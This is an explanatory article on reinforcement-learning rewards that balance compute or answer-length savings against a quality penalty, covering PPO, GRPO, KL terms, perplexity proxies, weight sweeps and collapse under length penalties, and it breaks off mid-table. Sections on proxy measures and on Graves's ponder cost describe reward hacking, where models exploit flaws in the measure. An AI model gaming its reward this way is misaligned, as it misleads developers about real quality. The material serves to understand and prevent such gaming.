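# Rewards that trade cost against quality in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, and how the quality measure gets gamed

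## What is a reward with a quality penalty?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce outputs, scoring each output with a number called the reward, and updating the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers mostly use it to make language models better at something, but they also use it to make them cheaper to run. The reward then has two parts, a credit for what the model saves and a penalty for any quality lost as a result.

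A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it normally runs all of its layers, say 32, for each token. Many tokens are easy to predict and hardly need all 32 layers, such as the word after "the United States of". So an engineer attaches a small controller that decides, at each token and each layer, whether to run the layer or skip it. If the controller were rewarded only for skipping, it would learn to skip everything, and the model would produce rubbish. The engineer therefore uses a reward that increases with the compute saved and decreases with the damage to the output. Wang (2026) used this kind of reward in *FBS* to tune a layer-skipping version of a 4-billion-parameter model.

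The general form is

R = αS − βL

Here S is the cost saving, the fraction of compute, tokens or memory saved relative to the unmodified model. L is the quality loss, the measured drop in quality relative to the same model. The weights α and β set how much the saving and the loss count, respectively. With both weights at 1, a controller that saves 30% with a quality loss of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.2. One that saves 60% with a loss of 0.5 gets only 0.1, so training would favour the first.

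### How the reward changes the model

Researchers call the model, or the part of it being trained, the policy. The policy gives each possible action or output a probability. In the layer-skipping case, the policy is the controller and its actions are "run" and "skip". When the aim is shorter answers, the policy is the whole language model and the output is the text it writes.

In each round of training, the policy samples a batch of outputs, and the scoring rule gives each output a reward. The update then shifts the parameters slightly, making outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less probable. The next round samples from the updated policy.

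Ordinary neural-network training is simpler than reinforcement learning, but it relies on calculating how the error changes when each parameter moves slightly. That calculation doesn't work for a skip decision, which is either yes or no and can't change slightly. Sampled text has the same problem, as *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) notes for its own objective. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only the score, so any procedure that returns a number can serve as the scoring rule, even a poor one.

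The advantage determines how strongly an update reinforces an output (if positive) or discourages it (if negative). It usually compares the output's reward with a baseline for what the policy earns on average. Developers want to make several updates from one batch of samples, but doing so naively often changes the policy enough to ruin it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization, or PPO, to limit these changes. PPO tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio so that the policy gets no extra credit for pushing it beyond a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit on policy changes, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

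PPO normally gets its baseline from a second network, trained alongside the policy to predict the reward. For a language model that second network is typically about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does away with it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and lets the group supply the baseline:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

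Suppose four answers to a maths problem earn 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages are +1.23, +0.74, −0.98 and −0.98. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If the other three answers had all earned 0.9, the same 0.7 answer would have a negative advantage, and training would discourage it. Dividing by the standard deviation also has side effects, which matter a good deal when the cost term is small. *OR Else* (2026) points out that how informative the comparison is depends on the size of the group and how varied its rewards are. The original experiments sampled 64 answers per question and raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. PPO and GRPO remain the main frameworks for this kind of training, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov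 States* (2026).

Many set-ups include one more term. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted it from the reward:

reward after the KL term = reward − κ · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

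With a strength κ of 0.04, an output that is twice as probable as it was under the starting model loses 0.04 × ln 2, or about 0.03. DeepSeekMath also used 0.04, but moved the penalty from the reward to the loss function to avoid complicating the advantages. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because their scoring rule was trustworthy only for text like the starting model's. In one of their tasks, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a passage sounded, and they expected optimizing it without restraint to produce incoherent text.

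The KL term penalizes any change in the output probabilities, including improvements, whereas L penalizes measured damage, so the KL term is not a quality penalty. Some recipes also omit it. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used GRPO variant, leaves it out on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out because a second copy of the model would not fit in memory. The evidence on the effects of omitting it is mixed. In *APO* (2025), models without the KL term did better on reasoning tasks for most of training but consistently worse on general benchmarks. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were sparse, though that experiment trained small models from scratch and, with no starting model to compare against, measured drift from the most recent sampling policy.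 A recipe without the KL term relies more heavily on the reward itself to prevent damage to the model.

### Negative log-likelihood, perplexity and teacher forcing

L needs a measurement. The cheapest one asks how well the model still predicts some fixed text.

Suppose the text has four tokens, and the full model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, each computed from the tokens before it. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is near 0 when the probability is near 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The four NLLs are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, an average of 1.15 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 3.16. This is roughly the uncertainty of picking among 3.16 equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

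Suppose the controller now skips some layers, and the last probability falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while the others stay the same. The average NLL rises to 1.32 and the perplexity to 3.76. L is then 0.17 if it is defined as the rise in NLL, or 0.60 if it is defined as the rise in perplexity. With the same β, the second definition makes the penalty for the same damage more than three times as heavy.

Both numbers come from teacher forcing, in which the evaluator fixes the text in advance and gives the model the true preceding tokens at every position. The model then assigns a probability to the true next token. This is fast, because a single pass can score every position, and it makes for a clean comparison, because the full model and the layer-skipping model are scored on the same text. But it doesn't test generation, where a model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

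### What developers count as cost and as quality

Skipped layers are only one kind of saving. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, uses less compute when the working is shorter, so its S is the fraction of tokens saved. Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, and a policy that chooses each layer's precision can be rewarded for the bits it saves per weight. A router sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and its saving is the share of large-model calls it avoids.

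The quality term is a separate choice. It may be the rise in NLL or perplexity described above, which gives a finely graded signal and needs only a reference text. For mathematics or code, it is more often a check of whether the final answer is correct. DAPO, for instance, gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and its stated reason is that learned scoring models are prone to gaming. The check is harder to fool, but it ignores everything except the final answer and works only when there is a correct answer to compare with.

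For open-ended writing, developers rely on scores from a judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate people. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four passages and trained a reward model to predict their choices. Such scores are noisy. On two of the tasks, the researchers themselves agreed on the best passage only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

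When the quality term is a right-or-wrong check, papers usually fix its weight at 1 and keep a single coefficient on cost, the penalty weight λ. A common version, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − λ × (its length in tokens) and a wrong answer 0. Arora and Zanette use a variant that measures an answer's length against the average length of correct answers to the same question, so that a hard problem that needs a long solution does not get a heavier penalty than an easy one.

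### Proxy measures and gaming

In each of these cases, L is a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality actually wanted. Developers use a language model's NLL on a fixed answer, for example, because it usually rises when the model gets worse and they can compute it thousands of times an hour.

Training reinforces any change to the policy that raises the measured reward, whether or not the change helps the user. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the measured reward while the intended quality stays flat or falls. It doesn't require anything like intent from the model, only a difference between the measure and the goal and enough sampling to find outputs that exploit it. Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

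Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes gaming from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does badly on new ones by the same measure. A model that games its reward has improved on the measure and would score well on new examples too, so testing on fresh data catches overfitting but can miss gaming entirely. One of his examples is a policy that repeats rare tokens because a flaw in the reward model gives them high scores.

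In other cases, it is harder to tell whether the model is gaming the measure. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labelers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, and the researchers suspected that some labelers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. But the summaries were more or less accurate, and it is not obvious that a reader would have been worse off.

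### Where the idea comes from

Researchers penalized networks for their own computation before large language models existed. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a network repeat its computation on each input as often as it needed and added a "ponder cost" to the training loss. The loss was then prediction error plus λ times (roughly) the number of steps used. It was differentiable, so he didn't need reinforcement learning, but it made the same tradeoff between quality and computation. He reported as a weakness that the network's behaviour was "quite sensitive" to λ and that he saw no obvious way to choose it. On a task of judging whether a string held an odd or even number of ones, mean error was below 5% for penalties of 0.03 and under, against nearly 40% for a network without the extra steps. On a logic task, larger penalties reduced the network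 to a single step, and the method no longer helped. The network solved an addition task perfectly at every setting he tried. In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) later confirmed the sensitivity on their own version of the odd-or-even task, where only a few values of λ worked and results varied widely between random seeds. They also noted that accuracy and computation are hard to compare because they come in different units.

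A footnote in Graves's paper describes an early case of gaming, in which networks exploited the cost measure. In a variant that penalized the expected number of steps, training produced networks that set the probability of stopping at the first step just below the threshold that would stop them. This high probability kept the expected number of steps low, so the penalty was small. The networks then kept computing and made their final output large enough to make up for the low weight the formula gave it.

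*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) soon applied the ponder cost to image networks, penalizing the number of layer-like units in use. It was a direct forerunner of layer skipping. In 2025 researchers turned to the length of reasoning. Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards had produced models that wrote thousands of tokens per problem. As *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) observes, such a reward is the same for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. Arora and Zanette put a length penalty on correct answers, and Kimi k1.5 and O1-Pruner used related schemes at about the same time. After only 100 training steps, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH and lost about one point of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it used roughly half as many tokens with about the same accuracy. But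 according to *Think Dense, Not Long*, simply mixing a length penalty into a correctness reward often makes the model worse.

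## What do the two weights do?

The two weights set a price on quality. Suppose policy A saves more than policy B but also loses more quality. A earns the higher reward when

α(S_A − S_B) > β(L_A − L_B)

Dividing both sides by β and by the extra saving gives

(L_A − L_B) / (S_A − S_B) < α/β

The left side is the quality lost per unit of extra saving. The right side is the exchange rate, the most measured loss worth accepting for one unit of saving. With α = β, an extra 10% saving is worth taking if it adds less than 0.1 to the loss. If β is four times α, the limit for the same saving drops to 0.025.

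### Choosing among three options

Suppose the layer-skipping controller has only three settings. The table gives each setting's reward at α = 1 for three values of β.

| Setting | S | L | Reward, β = 0.5 | Reward, β = 2 | Reward, β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −2.7 |

Heavy skipping saves 0.2 more than light skipping and loses 0.35 more, so it wins when β/α is below 0.2/0.35, or 0.57. Light skipping beats no skipping when 0.3α exceeds 0.05β, or when β/α is below 6. Above that, the best controller skips nothing. Light skipping therefore wins when β/α is between 0.57 and 6, a roughly tenfold range, so an engineer with these options could get it without choosing β precisely.

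Raising the exchange rate can never make the best policy save less. To see why, write e for the exchange rate, so that dividing the reward by β leaves eS − L. Suppose A is the best policy at rate e₁ and B is the best at a higher rate e₂. Then

e₁S_A − L_A ≥ e₁S_B − L_B

e₂S_B − L_B ≥ e₂S_A − L_A

Adding the two lines gives (e₂ − e₁)(S_B − S_A) ≥ 0, so B saves at least as much as A. The first line then implies that B also loses at least as much quality. This holds for any shape of trade-off, provided A and B are the best policies for their weights. Real training runs may stop well short of that.

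### Trade-offs that no weighting selects

If the loss from light skipping is 0.25 instead of 0.05, light skipping is still a reasonable choice for someone who wants some saving but can't accept a loss of 0.40. But no pair of weights makes it the best setting. It beats no skipping only when β/α is below 1.2, and it beats heavy skipping only when β/α is above 1.33. As an engineer lowers β, the best setting switches directly from no skipping to heavy skipping when β/α falls below 1.25.

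The reason is clearer on a plot with the saving on the horizontal axis and the loss on the vertical axis. A straight line from no skipping to heavy skipping passes through a loss of 0.24 at a saving of 0.3. Light skipping has the same saving but a loss of 0.25, so it lies just above the line. Options with equal reward also lie on a straight line, whose slope is the exchange rate. Whatever slope the engineer picks, either no skipping or heavy skipping earns a higher reward than light skipping. A weighted sum therefore misses any option that lies above a line between two others, even when no other single option has both a larger saving and a smaller loss.

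A policy that chooses at random can still reach the region. If it skips heavily on 60% of outputs and not at all on the rest, it saves 0.3 on average and loses 0.24, slightly less than light skipping loses. But the weighted sum does nothing to keep the policy there. At a ratio of exactly 1.25, every mixture of the two settings earns the same reward, and at any other ratio, either always skipping heavily or never skipping earns more. Holding the saving at 0.3 requires an addition to the weighted sum, such as a target for the saving and a weight that adjusts during training to meet it.

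The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across outputs. Under the mixture, 60% of outputs lose 0.40 each. If a loss of 0.3 makes an answer useless, the mixture makes that 60% useless despite its better average, while light skipping leaves every answer usable.

Random skipping also makes latency less predictable. Wang compared two ways of running a trained gate (the FBS name for the controller): skipping each layer at random with its learned probability, or skipping it only if that probability exceeded 0.8. Average latency was almost the same (535 and 532 milliseconds), as was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (56.5% and 56.6%). But the standard deviation of latency over repeated timings was 22 milliseconds with random skipping and 6 with the threshold. The drawback of a threshold is that it removes any mixture the gate has learned. With the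 threshold at 0.8, a gate that has learned to skip a layer 60% of the time will never skip it.

In practice, the jump from no skipping to heavy skipping is usually less abrupt because inputs differ. Suppose α = β = 1 and, on an easy question, the loss is 0.01 from light skipping and 0.05 from heavy skipping. The rewards are 0.29 and 0.45, so heavy skipping wins. On a hard question where the losses are 0.40 and 1.2, both rewards are negative, so running every layer is best. With equal numbers of the two questions, the policy saves 0.25 and loses 0.025 on average. As the engineer changes the exchange rate, different questions switch settings at different points, so the average changes more smoothly than the choice on any one question.

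### How the KL term changes the optimum

Without a KL term, only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best. Doubling both α and β doubles every reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With a KL term of strength κ, the overall scale of the weights also matters, because the reward is weighed against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The best policy then has a simple formula:

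best probability of an output = starting probability × exp(R/κ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To derive it, write π for the policy's probability of an output and π₀ for the starting model's. The quantity to maximize is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of R − κ log(π/π₀). Since R equals κ log exp(R/κ), this is the same as

κ log Z − κ × (KL divergence of π from the formula above)

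The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the formula gives the maximum.

This numerical example uses the original three settings, with light skipping losing 0.05. The starting policy chooses no skipping 90% of the time, light skipping 8% and heavy skipping 2%, and κ is 0.1.

| Weights | No skipping | Light | Heavy | Average saving |
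|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| α = β = 0.1 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| α = β = 1 | 47% | 51% | 3% | 17% |
| α = β = 3 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 30% |

In all three trained cases, the exchange rate is 1 and light skipping has the highest reward. The common scale determines how far the policy moves towards light skipping. Dividing κ by ten would have the same effect as multiplying both weights by ten. Changing the ratio of the weights changes where the policy moves. With α at 1 and β cut to 0.25, the probabilities become 26%, 42% and 32%, and much of the added probability goes to heavy skipping.

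The KL term also softens the jump described above. A policy with this formula always keeps some randomness, so the probability of heavy skipping rises gradually as β/α falls past 1.25. The average saving can then land somewhere in between, but its value depends on the starting model and κ as much as on α and β.

All this describes the end point of training for a network flexible enough to represent the formula. A run that stops early may not reach that point, and larger weights can then matter simply because they make each update bigger. Under GRPO, multiplying both weights by the same factor doesn't make the updates bigger, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the factor.

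### The weights in a layer-skipping model

FBS is a useful test because Wang published a log of the reward and a small grid of weights. At each of the model's 32 layers, the gate computes a skip probability from the current token's internal state and a preview of the model's predicted next tokens. Wang first trained the gate without reinforcement learning, using a workaround that passes approximate gradients through the yes-or-no decision. Wang then used PPO to update only the gate and the module that produces the preview, over two passes through 10,000 multiple-choice questions, half from MMLU and half from CMMLU, its Chinese counterpart. The published settings list a clipping width of 0.2 but don't give a KL strength.

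The reward was

R = 0.1 × (fraction of compute saved) − 0.1 × max(0, rise in NLL per token)

The first term uses the estimated compute for generating an answer of up to 128 tokens, relative to the compute for running every layer. For the second term, the model processes the correct option's text with teacher forcing, once with skipping and once without. L is the difference in negative log-likelihood between the two runs, divided by the number of tokens in the option, with negative values replaced by zero.

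The formula makes that replacement for each question separately. Suppose skipping lowers the NLL by 0.2 on one question and raises it by 0.2 on another. The average change is zero, but the average loss is 0.1, because the gain counts as zero. The policy therefore can't make up for damaging some answers by becoming more confident about others, and it gets no reward for beating the full model. But on a question where light skipping lowers the NLL, the gate can skip more layers without increasing the loss until the NLL is back at the full model's level. Within a single option, the formula averages over the tokens before making the replacement, so a gain on one token can still offset a loss on another.

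The log covers five points in training:

| Step | Total reward | Credit for savings | Penalty | Layers skipped | Compute saved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 5% | 5% | 0.00 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 18% | 16% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.001 | 30% | 24% | 0.01 |
| 1,500 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 36% | 30% | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 40% | 32% | 0.02 |

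Nearly all the growth in reward comes from saved compute. The penalty never exceeds 0.002, so the log gives little evidence of how the gate would behave if skipping did serious damage.

In the last 500 steps, the share of skipped layers rises from 36% to 40% while the total reward stays at 0.030. The gate saves another 0.02 of the compute and the measured loss rises by 0.02, which matches the exchange rate of 1. As far as the rounded figures show, the two policies are equally good under this reward, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Wang's rule was to choose the most efficient setting without a statistically significant drop in quality. The main results use a gate that skips 36% of layers.

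Wang also trained with five combinations of weights and tested each gate at the same threshold of 0.8:

| α | β | Exchange rate | Layers skipped | Compute used | Latency (ms) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.78 | 590 | 56.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 28% | 0.76 | 555 | 56.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 36% | 0.70 | 532 | 56.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 45% | 0.66 | 515 | 56.3% |
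| 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 48% | 0.63 | 505 | 56.1% |

As the theory predicts, skipping rises with the exchange rate and is similar for combinations with the same rate. It is 25% and 28% at a rate of 0.5, and 45% and 48% at a rate of 2. Quadrupling the rate lowers the MMLU score by 0.6 points, though Wang found that code generation gets worse sooner under heavy skipping.

Doubling the weights adds three points of skipping in both pairs, and this remaining gap is harder to interpret. If the gate started at 5%, as in the log, larger weights may have increased skipping more in the same number of steps. But the gate that Wang trained without PPO already skipped 34.2% of layers. From there, an exchange rate of 0.5 should reduce skipping, and doubling the weights should reduce it further rather than add three points. Wang doesn't explain why the log begins at 5%. The gap may also be noise, since the grid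 doesn't show how much results vary across runs.

The comparison without PPO raises a more basic doubt about how much this reward contributed:

| Gate | Layers skipped | Latency (ms) | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy | CMMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without PPO | 34.2% | 551 | 6.2 | 56.3% | 57.2% |
| With PPO | 36.0% | 532 | 6.2 | 56.6% | 57.4% |

The unmodified model took 760 milliseconds. The gate without PPO accounts for 209 of the 228 milliseconds saved, or about 92%. Wang describes the further efficiency gain from reinforcement learning as small.

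Retraining with new weights also achieved little that changing the threshold couldn't. Wang varied the threshold of the gate trained with α = β = 0.1. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.65 raised skipping from 8% to 60%, a wider range than the weight grid covers. At a threshold of 0.85, this gate exactly matched the one trained with α = 0.05 on skipping, compute, latency and accuracy on both exams. At 0.75, it matched the one trained with β = 0.05 on skipping, compute and latency, and was 0.1 points less accurate on each exam. The weight grid fits the theory, but it is only five rows from one paper, on a system where the reward made little difference to the result.

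### Units as a hidden weight

Even when α equals β, the balance between S and L depends on their units, and the units of L are unclear in FBS. In the log at step 2,000, perplexity is up by 0.02 and the penalty is 0.002, which is β times the rise in perplexity. The main text, however, defines L in terms of NLL. A small rise in perplexity is roughly the perplexity times the rise in NLL, and perplexity on Wang's evaluation sets was about 6.2. If the answer options have a similar perplexity, a rise of 0.02 corresponds to a rise of about 0.003 in NLL. Under the main text's definition, the penalty should then have been about 0.0003, which the log would round to zero. An appendix describes the loss as an increase in NLL or perplexity but does not specify which one the run used.

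Measuring L in perplexity rather than NLL multiplies the effective β by about six. With α = β, a compute saving of 30% offsets a loss of up to 0.30. That lets perplexity rise from 6.2 to 8.4 if L is in NLL, but only to 6.5 if L is in perplexity. The factor grows with the text's perplexity, from about two at a perplexity of 2 to about twenty at a perplexity of 20, so a penalty on perplexity weighs damage to hard text much more heavily.

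At step 1,500, the logged penalty is zero to three decimal places, even though 36% of layers are skipped. If the penalty were computed for each question and then averaged, as the formula requires, a value this low would mean that hardly any question got noticeably worse. More likely, the logged penalty was computed from the average change in perplexity, in which improvements on some questions had already cancelled out declines on others.

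The size of the penalty also depends on whether the NLL is divided by the number of tokens. If the NLL of a five-token option rises by 0.3 per token, its total NLL rises by 1.5, and the option's probability falls to 22% of what it was. With the same β, a reward based on total NLL would penalize this rise five times as heavily.

S has the same problem. At FBS's default setting, the gate skips 36% of layers but saves only 30% of the compute, partly because skipping mostly doesn't reduce the compute used to read the prompt. Rewarding the share of skipped layers rather than the compute saved would have raised the effective α by a fifth. The time saved also depends on batch size. FBS cut latency by 30% with one request at a time, but by only 13% with batches of eight, although it still skipped 32% of layers. An operator who serves requests in batches of eight would get less than half the speed-up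 for the full quality loss.

### Weight sweeps in other systems

Arora and Zanette varied a single coefficient on answer length, here called λ, over 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. A wrong answer earned 0 and a correct one earned 1 − λf, where f is an S-shaped function of the answer's length that stays between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 for an answer of average length among the correct ones and 0.27 for an answer one standard deviation shorter. As expected, answers got steadily shorter and less accurate as λ increased. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model with λ at 0.2 went from about 14,000 tokens per answer to 9,000 and lost two percentage points of accuracy, or less than one problem.

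The run with λ = 0 is a control that many sweeps lack. Answers on MATH and AIME became shorter even without a length penalty, possibly because the starting models had never been trained with reinforcement learning. The penalty's effect is therefore only the difference from that run. At λ = 0.2, the difference was 22% of tokens on AIME and 77% on GSM8K.

At λ = 0.4, accuracy fell more sharply, though in theory it shouldn't have fallen at all. For any λ below 1, every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one, and Arora and Zanette prove that the best policy stays fully accurate if the model can represent any distribution over answers and can reach a correct answer to each problem. A real model can't make all its answers both short and right, so it has to trade accuracy for shorter answers. Suppose it loses some accuracy by shortening its answers by one standard deviation. With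 λ at 0.1, the reward rises as long as the model loses less than 2.4% of its correct answers. With λ at 0.4, the limit is 10.4%. The average length is also recalculated during training, so answers that were short a few steps ago become average, and the reward keeps favoring shorter ones.

Arora and Zanette attribute the damage at λ = 0.4 to length falling so quickly that the model probably couldn't adapt. The formula for the best policy under a KL term suggests that their runs were still far from any end point. They used a κ of 0.001, so even at λ = 0.1 the difference in reward between an average correct answer and one a standard deviation shorter, about 0.023, would eventually multiply the odds of the shorter answer by e²³, or roughly ten billion. A hundred training steps produce a far smaller change, so in a run this short λ affects how fast the model changes as well as the direction.

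The drop is sharper in *COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to manage a team of other models. For each task, the model writes a plan that specifies which worker models to use, what each should do and whose output it should read. The reward is the score for solving the task plus a token bonus, minus a smaller penalty for complicated plans. The bonus ranges from 1 for a plan that uses few tokens to 0 for one that uses many, and is lower if the answer is wrong. The table shows accuracy and average worker tokens per task for three weights on the bonus. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

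| Token weight | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 84.98%, 3,212 tokens | 94.69%, 4,801 tokens | 86.22%, 2,964 tokens |
| 1.5 | 84.32%, 2,148 tokens | 94.32%, 3,362 tokens | 86.22%, 2,056 tokens |
| 3.0 | 72.24%, 1,645 tokens | 86.20%, 2,455 tokens | 77.56%, 1,444 tokens |

The first doubling saves 30% to 33% of the tokens and lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points. The second doubling saves a further 23% to 30% and lowers accuracy by between 8 and 12 points. On MMLU, accuracy falls about 25 times as much per percent of tokens saved in the second doubling as in the first. Testing only the two lower weights would not have revealed this.

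Chen and colleagues chose their default weight of 1.5 using GSM8K and kept it for the other benchmarks, so the results on MMLU and AQuA are some evidence that a weight can transfer between tasks. It wouldn't transfer to a different definition of the bonus. The bonus falls from 1 to 0 between a lower and an upper token limit for each task, so halving the distance between the limits would double the reward for each token saved within that range. When the researchers halved the weight on complicated plans from 0.1 to 0.05, token use rose and accuracy fell by up to 0.4 points on all three benchmarks. A lighter penalty shouldn't hurt accuracy, so differences of that size in the table may well be noise. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 4 points and reduced token use by only 5% to 12%.

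Weights can also have unintended effects when the reward has no cost term and all of them apply to quality. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automated metrics scored how well each diagram followed the notation's rules, how easy it was to read and how well it matched the description. One version of the reward weighted the three scores equally. Three others each gave one score a weight of 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each.

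Rombach and colleagues report that equal weights consistently did better than all the targeted versions. Putting more weight on a score failed to improve it, and could make the model collapse into producing a narrow range of poor diagrams. By the earlier argument about the exchange rate, extra weight on one score can't lower that score under the best policy, leaving invalid diagrams aside. The problem must therefore come from the training, or from a difference between the training descriptions and the 105 used for testing.

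It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. The study tested only one degree of emphasis, 3:1:1, and another part of the reward affected its two models differently. Scoring invalid diagrams −1 instead of 0 helped keep Qwen from converging on a single template but had no measurable effect on Llama.

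## Why can a small cost penalty make training collapse?

Under GRPO, lowering the weight of a length penalty may not stop it from damaging a model. GRPO divides each answer's reward by the spread of rewards in its group. In some groups this division cancels the weight, so a tiny penalty affects the model as much as a large one.

### How the weight cancels

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, set out the algebra. Take a group of answers to one question that are all correct, with a reward of 1 − λ × (length in tokens). The answers then differ only in length, so

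group mean = 1 − λ × (mean length)

group standard deviation = λ × (standard deviation of length)

GRPO's formula then gives

advantage = λ × (mean length − its length) / (λ × standard deviation of length)

and λ drops out.

Four correct answers have lengths of 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens, with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 111.8. Each earns a reward of 1 minus λ times its length. With λ at 0.0001, the rewards run from 0.96 down to 0.93. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With λ at 0.000001, the rewards run from 0.9996 down to 0.9993, but the advantages are exactly the same because the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks in proportion to λ. Lowering λ therefore doesn't weaken the penalty's effect on these advantages unless λ reaches zero, when they all become zero.

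The cancellation isn't quite exact, because software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, λ has to fall to about 10⁻⁸ before these advantages halve. At that weight, a 10,000-token answer loses 0.0001 of its reward.

Suppose instead that the 400- and 600-token answers are correct, the other two are wrong, and a wrong answer gets a reward of 0. At λ = 0.0001, the correct answers get advantages of +1.02 and +0.98, and the wrong ones get −1.00 each. The gap between the two correct answers is 0.04, about a fortieth of the 1.79 gap between the same two lengths in the all-correct group. Dividing λ by ten divides the gap in the mixed group by ten. In a mixed group, then, λ controls the strength of the penalty as intended, and a small λ has little effect.

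When every answer in a group is wrong and wrong answers earn 0, the rewards are all equal and there is no update. If a wrong answer instead earns −λ × (its length), λ cancels again and the 400-token answer gets an advantage of +1.34, so training makes a wrong answer more likely because it was the shortest.

The share of each type of group depends on accuracy. With 16 answers per group, a model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time produces an all-correct group 0.3% of the time. At 95% accuracy the figure is 44%, and at 99% it is 85%. The pressure to be brief therefore grows as the model improves, even with λ fixed. It should ease once short answers start to fail, because the groups become mixed and correctness dominates the advantage. But this correction happens separately for each question, and a tendency toward short answers learned on easy questions may carry over to hard ones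 before the correction takes effect.

### A controlled study of collapse

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* is the most direct test of small length weights. The researchers trained the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 maths problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per group. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. Runs differed in the weight on the length of wrong answers, here called w. Two runs with different random seeds used a w of 0, and one run each used 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

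The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and mean tokens per answer. The starting model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

| Step | w = 0, first run | w = 0, second run | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2%, 5,142 | 87.8%, 4,753 | 89.2%, 4,666 | 88.0%, 4,793 | 88.2%, 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
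| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 87.6%, 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8%, 2,571 | 55.8%, 984 | 62.4%, 881 | 56.0%, 594 | 67.8%, 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

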